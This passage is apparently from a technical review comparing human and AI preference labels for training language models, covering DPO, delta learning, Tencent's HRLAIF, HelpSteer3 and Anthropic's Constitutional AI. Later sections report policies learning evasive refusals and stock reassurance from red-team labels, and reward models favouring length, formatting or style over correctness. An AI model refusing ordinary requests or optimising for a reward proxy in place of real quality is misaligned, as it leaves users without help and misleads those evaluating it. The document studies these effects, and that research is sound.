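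Their other explanation uses a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one action, receives a reward and is done. The 100 possible actions stand for possible answers and are ranked by their true reward. The teacher's choices cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The SFT policy learns from 500,000 actions sampled from the teacher. For AI feedback, the researchers sample 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, label each pair by the true reward and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model $r_\phi$. The best policy under that model has the form given earlier for DPO, with the student in place of the SFT model and $\beta = 0.1$.

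Training therefore multiplies the student's original probability of an action $a$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(r_\phi(a)/\beta)$, so an action that the student almost never takes can remain rare even if its reward is high. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a very good action has a reward 0.4 higher than the student's usual choice, its probability relative to that choice rises by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$. If the student took it one ten-millionth as often before training, its probability is still negligible afterwards. The million sampled actions would probably not include it, so the reward model's score for it would also be an extrapolation.

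In this example, the SFT policy earned a higher average reward than the AI-feedback policy, although its choices were more spread out. The labels were perfect, but the student never sampled the highest-reward actions. A lower $\beta$ would let the policy move further from the student, but the policy would then rely more on the reward model's estimates. The AI-feedback policy could earn the higher average reward if the student sometimes sampled actions above the 80th percentile.

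The bandit example fits only some of the main experiments. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, no pair contained an answer written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 as critic could only pick the better of two weaker answers. But every pair contained a GPT-4 answer when GPT-4 was the teacher, so a lack of good samples cannot explain why feedback added so little. A simpler explanation here is that the policy had already learned most of what it could from those answers by imitating them.

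### What the study implies for human labels

The study did not train a policy on human labels, so it cannot show whether those labels would have done better or worse than GPT-4's. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to RLHF, where earlier work had documented gains over imitation. They suggest that the difference lies in who writes the examples. People who write answers in bulk may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write the long, detailed answers they would choose in a comparison, whereas a strong language model can write a detailed answer as easily as it can choose one.

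A stronger teacher cannot explain the near-tie in the Google experiment, because the AI-feedback and human-feedback policies had essentially the same examples and pairs. It could explain part of the gain that both made over SFT. Testing this for summaries would require comparing them with an SFT model that imitated PaLM 2 Large instead of Reddit posters, but raters were not shown such a model. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey, notes that some policies have improved on SFT with a labeler of their own size, and a stronger model cannot explain those gains.

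### When answers and labels change together

A similar problem affects comparisons of whole preference datasets. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, on 14 public datasets. They used DPO each time and averaged the results over six categories of benchmark: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. These are some of their results:

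| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic dialogue | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

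Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data generally works better than human-labeled data. Dataset size does not explain UltraFeedback's lead, since a random sample of 60,908 Anthropic pairs gave an average score of 57.8. But the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, and the 3.2-point gap could come from any of these differences. The Anthropic replies came from the company's own 2022 models, while UltraFeedback contains answers by many models to prompts from several other datasets.

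The average also depends on what the benchmarks reward. Training on 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on anonymous models' answers, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. Excluding the safety category moves the resulting policy's average from below the SFT model's to 52.2, the highest for any human-labeled dataset in the table. The averages without safety are 51.1 for Anthropic's data and 54.8 for UltraFeedback.

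AlpacaFarm comes closest to comparing labels alone, because it has both human and GPT-4 preferences within one project. However, the GPT-4 set is twice as large. Both policies also stayed within 0.6 points of the SFT model, so the 0.7-point difference between them is weak evidence about the labels.

One experiment counts against the idea that the gains depend on strong models writing the answers. Ivison and colleagues sorted the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middle and weak groups and took answer pairs for 10,000 prompts from each. Training on these sets gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. If the gains depended on good answers, the strong group should have scored highest. The researchers infer that GPT-4's choices between answers matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

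The test doesn't fully support that inference, since GPT-4 labeled all three sets and the quality of the labels never varied. The gains were also small, between 0.5 and 1.3 points over SFT, compared with 4.2 points for the full dataset. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers did vary the labeling method for the same answers. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's single overall score gave an average of 60.3, and choosing them by the mean of its scores on separate aspects gave 61.0.

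### Weak answers with a clear difference in quality

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed both the strong teacher and the strong labeler. They hypothesize that preference training can improve a model even when neither answer in a pair is better than the model's own, as long as one is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta.

A toy experiment illustrates the idea. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4, closer to the number in the answers it was imitating. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two, it used 81.1. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO on the original pairs had taught the model to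 add headings, and it went far beyond the number in either answer. This is absurd for headings, but the same extrapolation could be useful for accuracy or reasoning.

The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its original preference data contained answers from strong models to 271,000 prompts, scored by GPT-4o for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and had two small models from one family answer them. They labeled the larger model's answer as better every time, without reading it. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

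| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original data, and even answers from a model 11 points worse than the policy helped. A further test kept the answers the same and changed only the labels. GPT-4o relabeled the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it agreed with the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, on 80.5% of them. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on the size rule, so on average the stronger labeler did no better than a rule that ignores the content of the answers. Results were similar on most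 benchmarks, with AlpacaEval 2 the main exception.

These results are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Sharma and colleagues, that imitating a strong teacher leaves little for preference training to add. Tülu's SFT model had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, yet training on pairs of weak answers improved it by 6.2 points. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B Qwen model also helped more than further SFT on answers from the 72B model. Geng and colleagues note that more SFT may have helped less because the model had already imitated strong answers. The two studies also measured different things. Sharma and colleagues relied on a judge's preferences, while most of the Tülu benchmarks test knowledge or specific skills such as mathematics and coding.

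Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score samples of their answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in quality between the paired models' answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or the 14B model left the policy worse than it was before training. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Both were much better than the policy's own answers, so the researchers suspect that this taught the policy to avoid good behavior.

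### Why a difference between weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each point to one of two classes. A student learns from two teachers, and training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable. These effects cancel when the teachers agree, so only their disagreements affect the student. In each disagreement one teacher must be right, because there are only two labels. If the better teacher is right on 70% of points and the worse on 60%, and their errors are independent, 28% of points push the student toward the correct label and 18% push it toward the wrong one.

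The student can still get worse if the teachers' errors reinforce its own. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the ideal ones, so that accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Training helps when

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where $\alpha_c$ belongs to the better teacher, $\alpha_r$ to the worse one and $\alpha_0$ to the student. The quantity $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. With randomly drawn teachers and many parameters, $s$ is usually small. In this example, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

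Unlike random draws, however, two language models from one family may differ in formatting or length as consistently as they do in quality, and a policy can learn those differences instead of quality. The proof shows when such errors would be harmful, but not how common they are in practice.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the design of Sharma and colleagues with a 2026 frontier model as teacher and critic. Newer work has mostly tested the contrast between the two responses in each preference pair, using small and medium-sized open models.

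The strongest objection to delta learning comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on its original preference data, in which a language model had judged answers from many models. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. They then had pairs of models write new answers to the same prompts and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these answers instead lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points across the model pairs. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also improved when trained on their original data, but improved much less or got worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

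The researchers attribute this to style. Suppose that the larger model uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who guesses which answer carries the "preferred" label from headings alone will be right with probability

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%, although headings may have nothing to do with quality. A larger dataset does not help, because every pair repeats the same cue. With many models, a model that often uses headings wins some comparisons and loses others, so headings become less informative. When Curci and colleagues added more models and kept the size rule, most policies recovered part of the loss. This is their best evidence that variety among the answers matters, because the main comparison also replaced the judge's labels with the size rule.

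Their argument may also apply to Sharma and colleagues. Each pair in that study compared a response from a fixed teacher with one from the policy's own SFT model, so any habit that GPT-4 had and the SFT model lacked could have predicted the label. This might be another reason why feedback added so little when GPT-4 filled both roles, though nobody has tested it on those data. The argument also conflicts with a result from Geng and colleagues, who found that training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B worked as well as training it on the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8). The policies, answer-writing models and benchmarks all differed, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

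In a larger training project, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), using stronger models to write the answers was not enough to improve the preference data. The developers tried this first and saw no gain over the data from the earlier OLMo 2 models, probably because both answers in a pair were now too good to differ much. They did better when they kept a GPT model as the judge and deliberately built pairs with a larger gap in quality, which supports the importance of contrast. Adding pairs labeled by model size helped further, since the two kinds of data improved different skills.

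*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to reasoning. Its policy model, Nemotron-8B, improved about as much from preference pairs that set s1-7B's solutions against s1-3B's as from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The choice of teacher mattered far more under supervised fine-tuning, where imitating DeepSeek-R1 helped the policy and imitating s1-7B made it worse.

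In another experiment, Lee, Zhou and colleagues took all the solutions from one model and varied whether the preferred and rejected ones were correct. The policy's average on mathematics rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, even with incorrect solutions ranked above correct ones. Ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones worked best, but beat the worst combination by only about a point. If training on pairs with the wrong answer ranked higher can produce a gain, improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that the labels were good. In the Tülu researchers' control, by contrast, reversing the preferences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 63.2.

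Labeling by model size also fails in some cases. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the researchers could check size-based labels against known answers for only 18% to 24% of pairs, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. In the pairs they could check, the labels were right 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning. Pairs from the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter models in one family of search models did not improve a stronger policy.

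### Which parts each study held fixed

The table below lists what differed between the two sides of each main comparison. "Same" means that both sides shared that part of the pipeline. Only three comparisons change the labels and essentially nothing else: the Google experiment, the one by Xu and colleagues, and the relabeling of the weak Qwen pairs. Only the first two include human labels.

| Comparison | Example answers | Candidate pairs | Labels | Evaluation |
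|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google study: human or AI labels | Same | Same | People or PaLM 2 Large | Same: people |
| Xu and colleagues: human or AI labels | Same | Same | People or GPT-4o | Same: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Yeh and Li: original or AI labels | Changed with the labels | Same | Original or GPT-4o | Same: reward models |
| Sharma and colleagues: AI feedback or SFT on the critic's answers | GPT-3.5, or the critic | AI-feedback side only | AI-feedback side only | Same: the critic |
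| Sharma and colleagues: one model as teacher and critic, with or without AI feedback | Same teacher, 10% or all of the prompts | AI-feedback side only | AI-feedback side only | Same: the critic |
| Ivison and colleagues: whole datasets | Same | Changed | Changed | Same: benchmarks |
| Ivison and colleagues: strong, middle or weak answers | Same | Changed | Same: GPT-4 | Same: benchmarks |
| Geng and colleagues: weak pairs or Tülu 3 data | Same | Changed | Model size or GPT-4o | Same: benchmarks |
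| Geng and colleagues: weak pairs relabeled | Same | Same | Model size or GPT-4o | Same: benchmarks |
| Curci and colleagues: one pair of models or many models with a judge | Same | Changed | Model size or a judge model | Same: benchmarks |

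## The case that human labels are still better on some tasks

The near-tie in the Google experiment is an average over many Reddit posts and conversations, so fuller or better-written answers to some prompts can hide a loss of accuracy on others. People who defend human labels expect AI labels to do worst where the AI cannot tell whether an answer is right. Testing that requires separate results for each kind of task and a measure of correctness alongside the win rate.

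In *HRLAIF* (2024), Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, trained a chat model on ChatGPT's labels. People preferred this model's answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but they found fewer of its answers satisfactory than the SFT model's.

### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

The researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese and English text, then fine-tuned it on answers from GPT models to produce the initial policy. For preference training, they gathered nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts: one from the fine-tuned model, four from similar models and four from other models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo each pair of answers in both orders and had it write a comparison before scoring them. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the policy with PPO.

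An outside team of about 20 people then judged answers to 240 Chinese prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Separately, they marked each answer as satisfactory if it was honest, harmless and helpful. The table compares the SFT model with policies taken midway through two training runs, one on ChatGPT's plain labels and one on labels that the researchers improved by a method described below. Ties count as half a win.

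| Category | Satisfactory: SFT | Satisfactory: plain labels | Satisfactory: improved labels | Win rate over SFT: plain labels | Win rate over SFT: improved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 95% | 95% | 100% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Rewriting | 35% | 25% | 30% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Code | 45% | 45% | 45% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Writing | 90% | 90% | 95% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Classification | 80% | 65% | 75% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
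| Extraction | 70% | 55% | 65% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Knowledge | 45% | 50% | 55% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Summaries | 80% | 70% | 80% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 25% | 25% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | 40% | 30% | 35% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Safety | 90% | 95% | 100% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Multiple choice | 60% | 55% | 75% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| All | 62.9% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

With plain labels, the policy won 58.1% of comparisons against the SFT model, but its share of satisfactory answers fell by 4.6 points. Late in that run, the share was down to 54.6% and the win rate was down to 54.4%.

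Li and colleagues read the winning answers and found that most improved on the style or detail of SFT answers that were already satisfactory. For example, every version of the model correctly answered that a $25 haircut with a 15% tip costs $28.75, and the trained versions won because they also explained the tip. The extra detail could also introduce errors. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy trained on plain labels added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem, and the reviewers marked the answer unsatisfactory.

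The researchers attribute the problem to ChatGPT's labels. They had people check 500 pairs in each main category and found that, excluding ties, ChatGPT's choice matched the human one on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems, 48% of multiple-choice questions, and 57% of a mixed group of reasoning, reading and summary tasks. ChatGPT tended to reward detail and an appealing style even when the answer was wrong, so the reward model learned little about correctness.

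This explanation fits open questions, where the labels were most accurate and the policy won 85% of comparisons without losing any satisfactory answers. It fits mathematics less well. The labels there were barely better than chance, yet the share of satisfactory answers stayed at 25%, and the policy improved somewhat on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The share of satisfactory answers fell most in classification and extraction, for which Li and colleagues do not report labeling accuracy.

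### A fix that depends on an answer key

Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback is called "hybrid" because of these improved labels. For mathematics and multiple-choice prompts, ChatGPT first compared the final result in each answer with a standard answer. Every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, and ChatGPT judged the reasoning only among the correct answers. Pairs of wrong answers contributed nothing to the reward model's loss. Agreement with people rose to 82% on multiple choice and 80% on mathematics.

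After training on these labels, the policy gave satisfactory answers to 65% of prompts, up from 62.9% for the SFT model, and kept most of the gain in win rate. Compared with plain labels, the biggest improvement was on multiple choice, where four more answers out of 20 were satisfactory. The mathematics result did not change. Classification, extraction and summaries each recovered by two answers, although the method had not changed how ChatGPT labeled those tasks. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that better labels on some tasks stabilize the whole model, but differences of two answers per category could also be due to chance. The new run also included about 1,000 extra pairs of harmful and harmless answers, which may explain the better safety result.

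The overall fall with plain labels, from 151 satisfactory answers to 140, is also uncertain. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points if the two sets of ratings were independent. The true interval is probably narrower because both policies answered the same prompts. Automatic benchmarks give stronger evidence of a loss. Across four tests of Chinese and English knowledge, coding and school mathematics, the average fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps of training on plain labels, but stayed at 47.3 with improved labels. Stopping sooner would have avoided most of the decline, since the best checkpoint of the plain-label run scored 47.1. But it might also have given up the gain in preference, since the win rate was only 51.5% at the early checkpoint that people rated.

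Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels, so their results show a weakness in ChatGPT's labels but not that human labels would have done better. Human pairwise choices might have encouraged some of the same changes. On classification, the raters preferred the plain-label policy overall, although it gave three fewer satisfactory answers out of 20. Each of their individual choices could still have been correct. If the policy lost on those three prompts and won 11.5 of the other 17 on style or detail, its win rate would be the 57.5% in the table. The fix, which was to check answers against standard ones, didn't rely on human preferences either. The standard answers mostly came with the datasets, and for private data people could write them in advance. Checking against them raised the cost of labeling a prompt's nine answers from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, while the researchers estimated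 that human labels would cost about ¥150.

### Labels from human specialists

Labels from people who know the subject would make a stronger case for human feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs for which NVIDIA hired such labelers. Nearly half the pairs concern general questions, and the rest cover STEM, code, and 13 languages other than English. Labelers needed a relevant degree for STEM, professional software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. They could search the web but could not use language models. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale. The researchers kept the three closest judgments and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely.

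To compare datasets, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting point, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They scored them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test whether a reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one:

| Training data | Source of labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
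| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and language models | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and language models | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Reward models trained only on human labels did better on both benchmarks than those trained on the two mixed collections. This is consistent with an advantage for careful human labeling, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and none of them uses only AI labels.

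The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct against some of these reward models. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English HelpSteer3 reward model and to 80.7 with an earlier NVIDIA reward model. On the coding part of WildBench, another benchmark, its score rose from 51.7 to 62.0 with the HelpSteer3 model and to 57.6 with the earlier one. The earlier reward model had also learned from human labels, so the comparison suggests that newer human data can be better than older data. It does not show how a current AI labeler would have done on the same pairs.

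Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no evidence on how well language models label compared with human specialists. They point instead to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were still hiring specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. The hiring shows that these companies value human work, but not necessarily for preference labels. Specialists can also write prompts or difficult tasks, and *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes this as a main use of human data today.

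In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 and on AI-labeled data, using SFT and then DPO. For the AI-labeled data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and both answers, and Qwen3 32B chose between them. Another language model judged the trained policies.

Whether human or synthetic data worked better depended on the task. On helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did better with 10,000 human-labeled general-domain pairs from HelpSteer3 than with any amount of synthetic data the researchers tried, up to nearly 100,000 pairs. Olmo 3 7B did better with synthetic data. On summaries, all three models did better with synthetic data than with 10,000 of OpenAI's human-labeled pairs. Llama, for example, won 72% of comparisons against the reference summaries after its best synthetic run and 59%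 after training on human data.

Differences in who wrote the answers could explain much of this pattern. HelpSteer3's answers came from 17 models with up to 340 billion parameters, while the synthetic ones came from a single small model. For summaries, the small model had the advantage because it was several years newer than OpenAI's collection, which dates from 2020. The SFT stage imitated the preferred answers, so on both tasks the data with the stronger writers may have had an advantage unrelated to the labels.

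### Medicine, law and languages other than English

In medicine, several studies have trained models with help from doctors, but mostly through rubrics instead of preference labels. A rubric is a list of criteria that a model uses to score each answer during training. *ClinAlign (2026)* compares rubrics drafted by a language model with versions revised by doctors. Models trained on the revised rubrics did better on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and were more consistent about when to refer a patient to urgent care.

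The researchers next extracted general principles from the doctors' work and had a model use them to write new rubrics. Policies trained with these rubrics on the same 7,034 questions performed as well as those trained with the doctors' rubrics, and sometimes slightly better. Using the same method on 16,872 more queries from real users improved the results further. The doctors improved the training signal, but a model could apply their standards to new questions once the researchers had extracted them.

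In *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)*, language models wrote medical rubrics with or without a reference answer. Policies trained on the rubrics written with a reference answer did better, even compared with those trained on GPT-4o's rubrics, the best of those written without one. As with Tencent's answer key, the AI model did better when it had reliable information about the right answer.

*Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation (2024)* describes a model that was trained first on AI feedback and then, with DPO, on physicians' preference labels. Two of the three physicians saw fewer invented or inaccurate details after one round. Because the human labels came second, the improvement may be due to the extra round of training on the model's remaining errors, regardless of who labeled them.

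There is less evidence from law, and *LegalRewardBench (2026)* does not compare human labels with AI labels as training data. It introduces a human-verified test of reward models on legal questions and finds that training them specifically on legal preferences brought limited and inconsistent gains. Giving the reward model a reference answer helped much more reliably.

The Tencent evaluation provides results in Chinese, but it has no matching human evaluation in English, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT's labels were worse because of the language. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs, 30% of which are Chinese, had the highest RM-Bench score of the reward models in the table above, but RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety and does not report results by language. The model scored higher largely because it was less likely to prefer a wrong answer that was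 longer. When the right and wrong answers were equally concise, the English reward model was 84.6% accurate and the multilingual one was 84.7% accurate. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The policy trained against the multilingual reward model still reached only 69.8 on Arena Hard.

### When human labels reward the worse answer

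Human labelers have biases of their own. Lambert lists preferences for answers that are long or heavily formatted, that agree with the user, and that begin well.

HelpSteer3's code labels show that even qualified people's labels can train a model to favor something other than correctness. Wang and colleagues asked the labelers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was right. A reward model trained only on these pairs chose the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding problems, little better than chance, while one trained only on the STEM pairs did so 66.7% of the time. On RM-Bench, the code-trained model scored 94.0% when the correct answer was also the longer or better formatted one and 52.2% when the wrong answer had that advantage. The labelers followed their instructions, and readable code is useful, but a developer who wants working programs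 would need other data, such as test results.

Some data described as human feedback contain no deliberate judgments of quality. Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset on which neither kind of label helped in the Google study, derives its preference labels from Reddit votes. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on it made all three of their models worse. They suggest that comments gain votes for being funny, visible and in line with a community's norms, and that forum comments are poor examples for an assistant to imitate. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a large difference in votes did not solve the problem.

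Evidence from training also indicates that removing errors from human labels helps. Besides their gain from automatic correction, Xu and colleagues got better policies by combining AI labels with human labels on a selected 6–7% of pairs than by using the full original set. They attribute the improvement to cleaner data. *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)* reports that people labeled less accurately without language models than with them, especially on objective tasks. This result is based on agreement between labels, not on policies trained separately on each kind.

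For mathematics and other problems with a checkable answer, the evidence favors checking answers over relying on the unaided judgment of people or models. ChatGPT's failures in the Tencent study are a poor guide to how newer labelers perform, because those can use tools to verify an answer. On summaries, the controlled comparisons by Google and by Xu and colleagues found near-ties, and later work shows no advantage for human labels. Careful human data has its best results on general helpfulness, where HelpSteer3 beat synthetic data for two of three models, though stronger writers produced its answers. In medicine, doctors have improved training by defining what a good answer contains. These studies haven't tested whether doctors' choices between finished answers would also beat a current model's.

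### Why so little human data is public

A fair test of specialist labels needs a large set of pairs with human judgments, and few organizations can produce or share one. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Wang and colleagues published their labels, guidelines and filtering rules, but they trained a Llama model that Meta had already trained on preferences.

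Many new projects use AI feedback or an existing reward model, so they never produce human labels that anyone could compare. Cost is only part of the reason. Companies that supply labelers have more demand than they can meet, and they favor large or prestigious customers. Buyers often have to book labelers for mathematics and code weeks ahead, and the standard contracts often forbid them to release the data. The labels also become less useful as the model being trained changes, so a team has to be ready to use each weekly delivery.

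Researchers comparing human and AI labels keep reusing the same few datasets, especially OpenAI's summaries from 2020 and Anthropic's conversations from 2022. HelpSteer3 is a better starting point for specialist tasks. Someone could have a current model relabel the dataset's STEM and code pairs, train one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and have specialists judge the results. The answers in those pairs come from models that were popular in August 2024, so both policies would still be learning from text unlike their own.

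## Harmlessness trained from AI feedback and from human red-team preferences

Harmlessness was the only task in the Google experiment on which human and AI labels produced clearly different policies. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels. But a policy can score well on this measure by declining to answer, and the human labels came from crowdworkers whose main aim was to make a model misbehave. Both facts affect how much can be concluded about AI labels from the 12-point lead.

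### How crowdworkers produced the red-team labels

Bai and colleagues recruited red-team workers through the online labor marketplaces MTurk and Upwork. The workers tried to draw out harmful replies, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. At each turn they chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so they could build on a bad answer and explore how far the model would go. The researchers did not define harm and told workers to use their own intuitions. They selected workers by the quality of their writing and did not check their labels. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

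Labels from workers who pick the more harmful of two replies can reward evasion. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi. One reply says "I can't answer that", and the other explains why breaking in is wrong and suggests asking the neighbor for the password. Neither does any harm, but a worker who has to pick one as more harmful may choose the longer reply because it at least discusses the subject. Training then treats the refusal as the better reply, and many such choices would teach the reward model to rate empty replies as the safest. Refusal is also easier for the policy to learn than a good explanation, because it only requires recognizing a dangerous request.

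Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the data contained few examples of good behavior after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to learn what they called "hostage negotiation", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it. Their labels taught the model what to avoid but rarely gave it a good reply to learn from. Yeh and Li later found that some pairs in Anthropic's data contain two harmful replies. A label on such a pair only identifies the less harmful one, so it doesn't show the model a good reply either.

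Some of the project's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers had also tried asking workers to choose the less harmful reply, but this confused some workers, who were trying to provoke harmful replies at the same time, and they made mistakes.

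### Constitutional AI step by step

Anthropic's next project replaced the human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests but explain its objections, and they wrote a list of principles for it to follow, which they called a constitution.

Anthropic's researchers started with a model trained by RLHF on helpfulness alone, which tended to comply with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 red-team prompts. A language model had written 140,335 of these, and the other 42,496 came from crowdworkers' attacks on Anthropic's models. The company described and released the attack data with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

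In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a written instruction to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking. The researchers repeated this cycle of critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

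The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Using more principles didn't raise the revisions' harmlessness scores, but it made the revisions more varied, so the policy had more kinds of answers to try during reinforcement learning.

The researchers then completed the supervised stage by fine-tuning a pretrained model on both the revisions and the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts. They included those answers so that the new model would remain useful.

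For the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. The AI labeler, a pretrained model with no preference training, read the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labeled A and B. One principle asked for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to A and B became a soft label. This stage also used 16 principles, and choosing one at random for each pair made the reward model more robust than using a single principle.

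The researchers trained one reward model on the AI harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels, then used it to train the policy. People still supplied the helpfulness preferences, the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and many of the red-team prompts. The AI labeler replaced them only in choosing the less harmful answer.

### Crowdworkers' ratings and what else changed

To evaluate the policies, crowdworkers held new conversations in which two models each offered a reply at every turn. The researchers collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models. The workers found the policies trained on AI harmlessness labels significantly less harmful than the RLHF policies, including the one trained on human red-team labels. The AI-label policies were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, and they almost never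 evaded a question. The model trained with only the supervised stage was more harmful than the policy trained on human red-team labels.

With too much training, the new policies became overly harsh toward users who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

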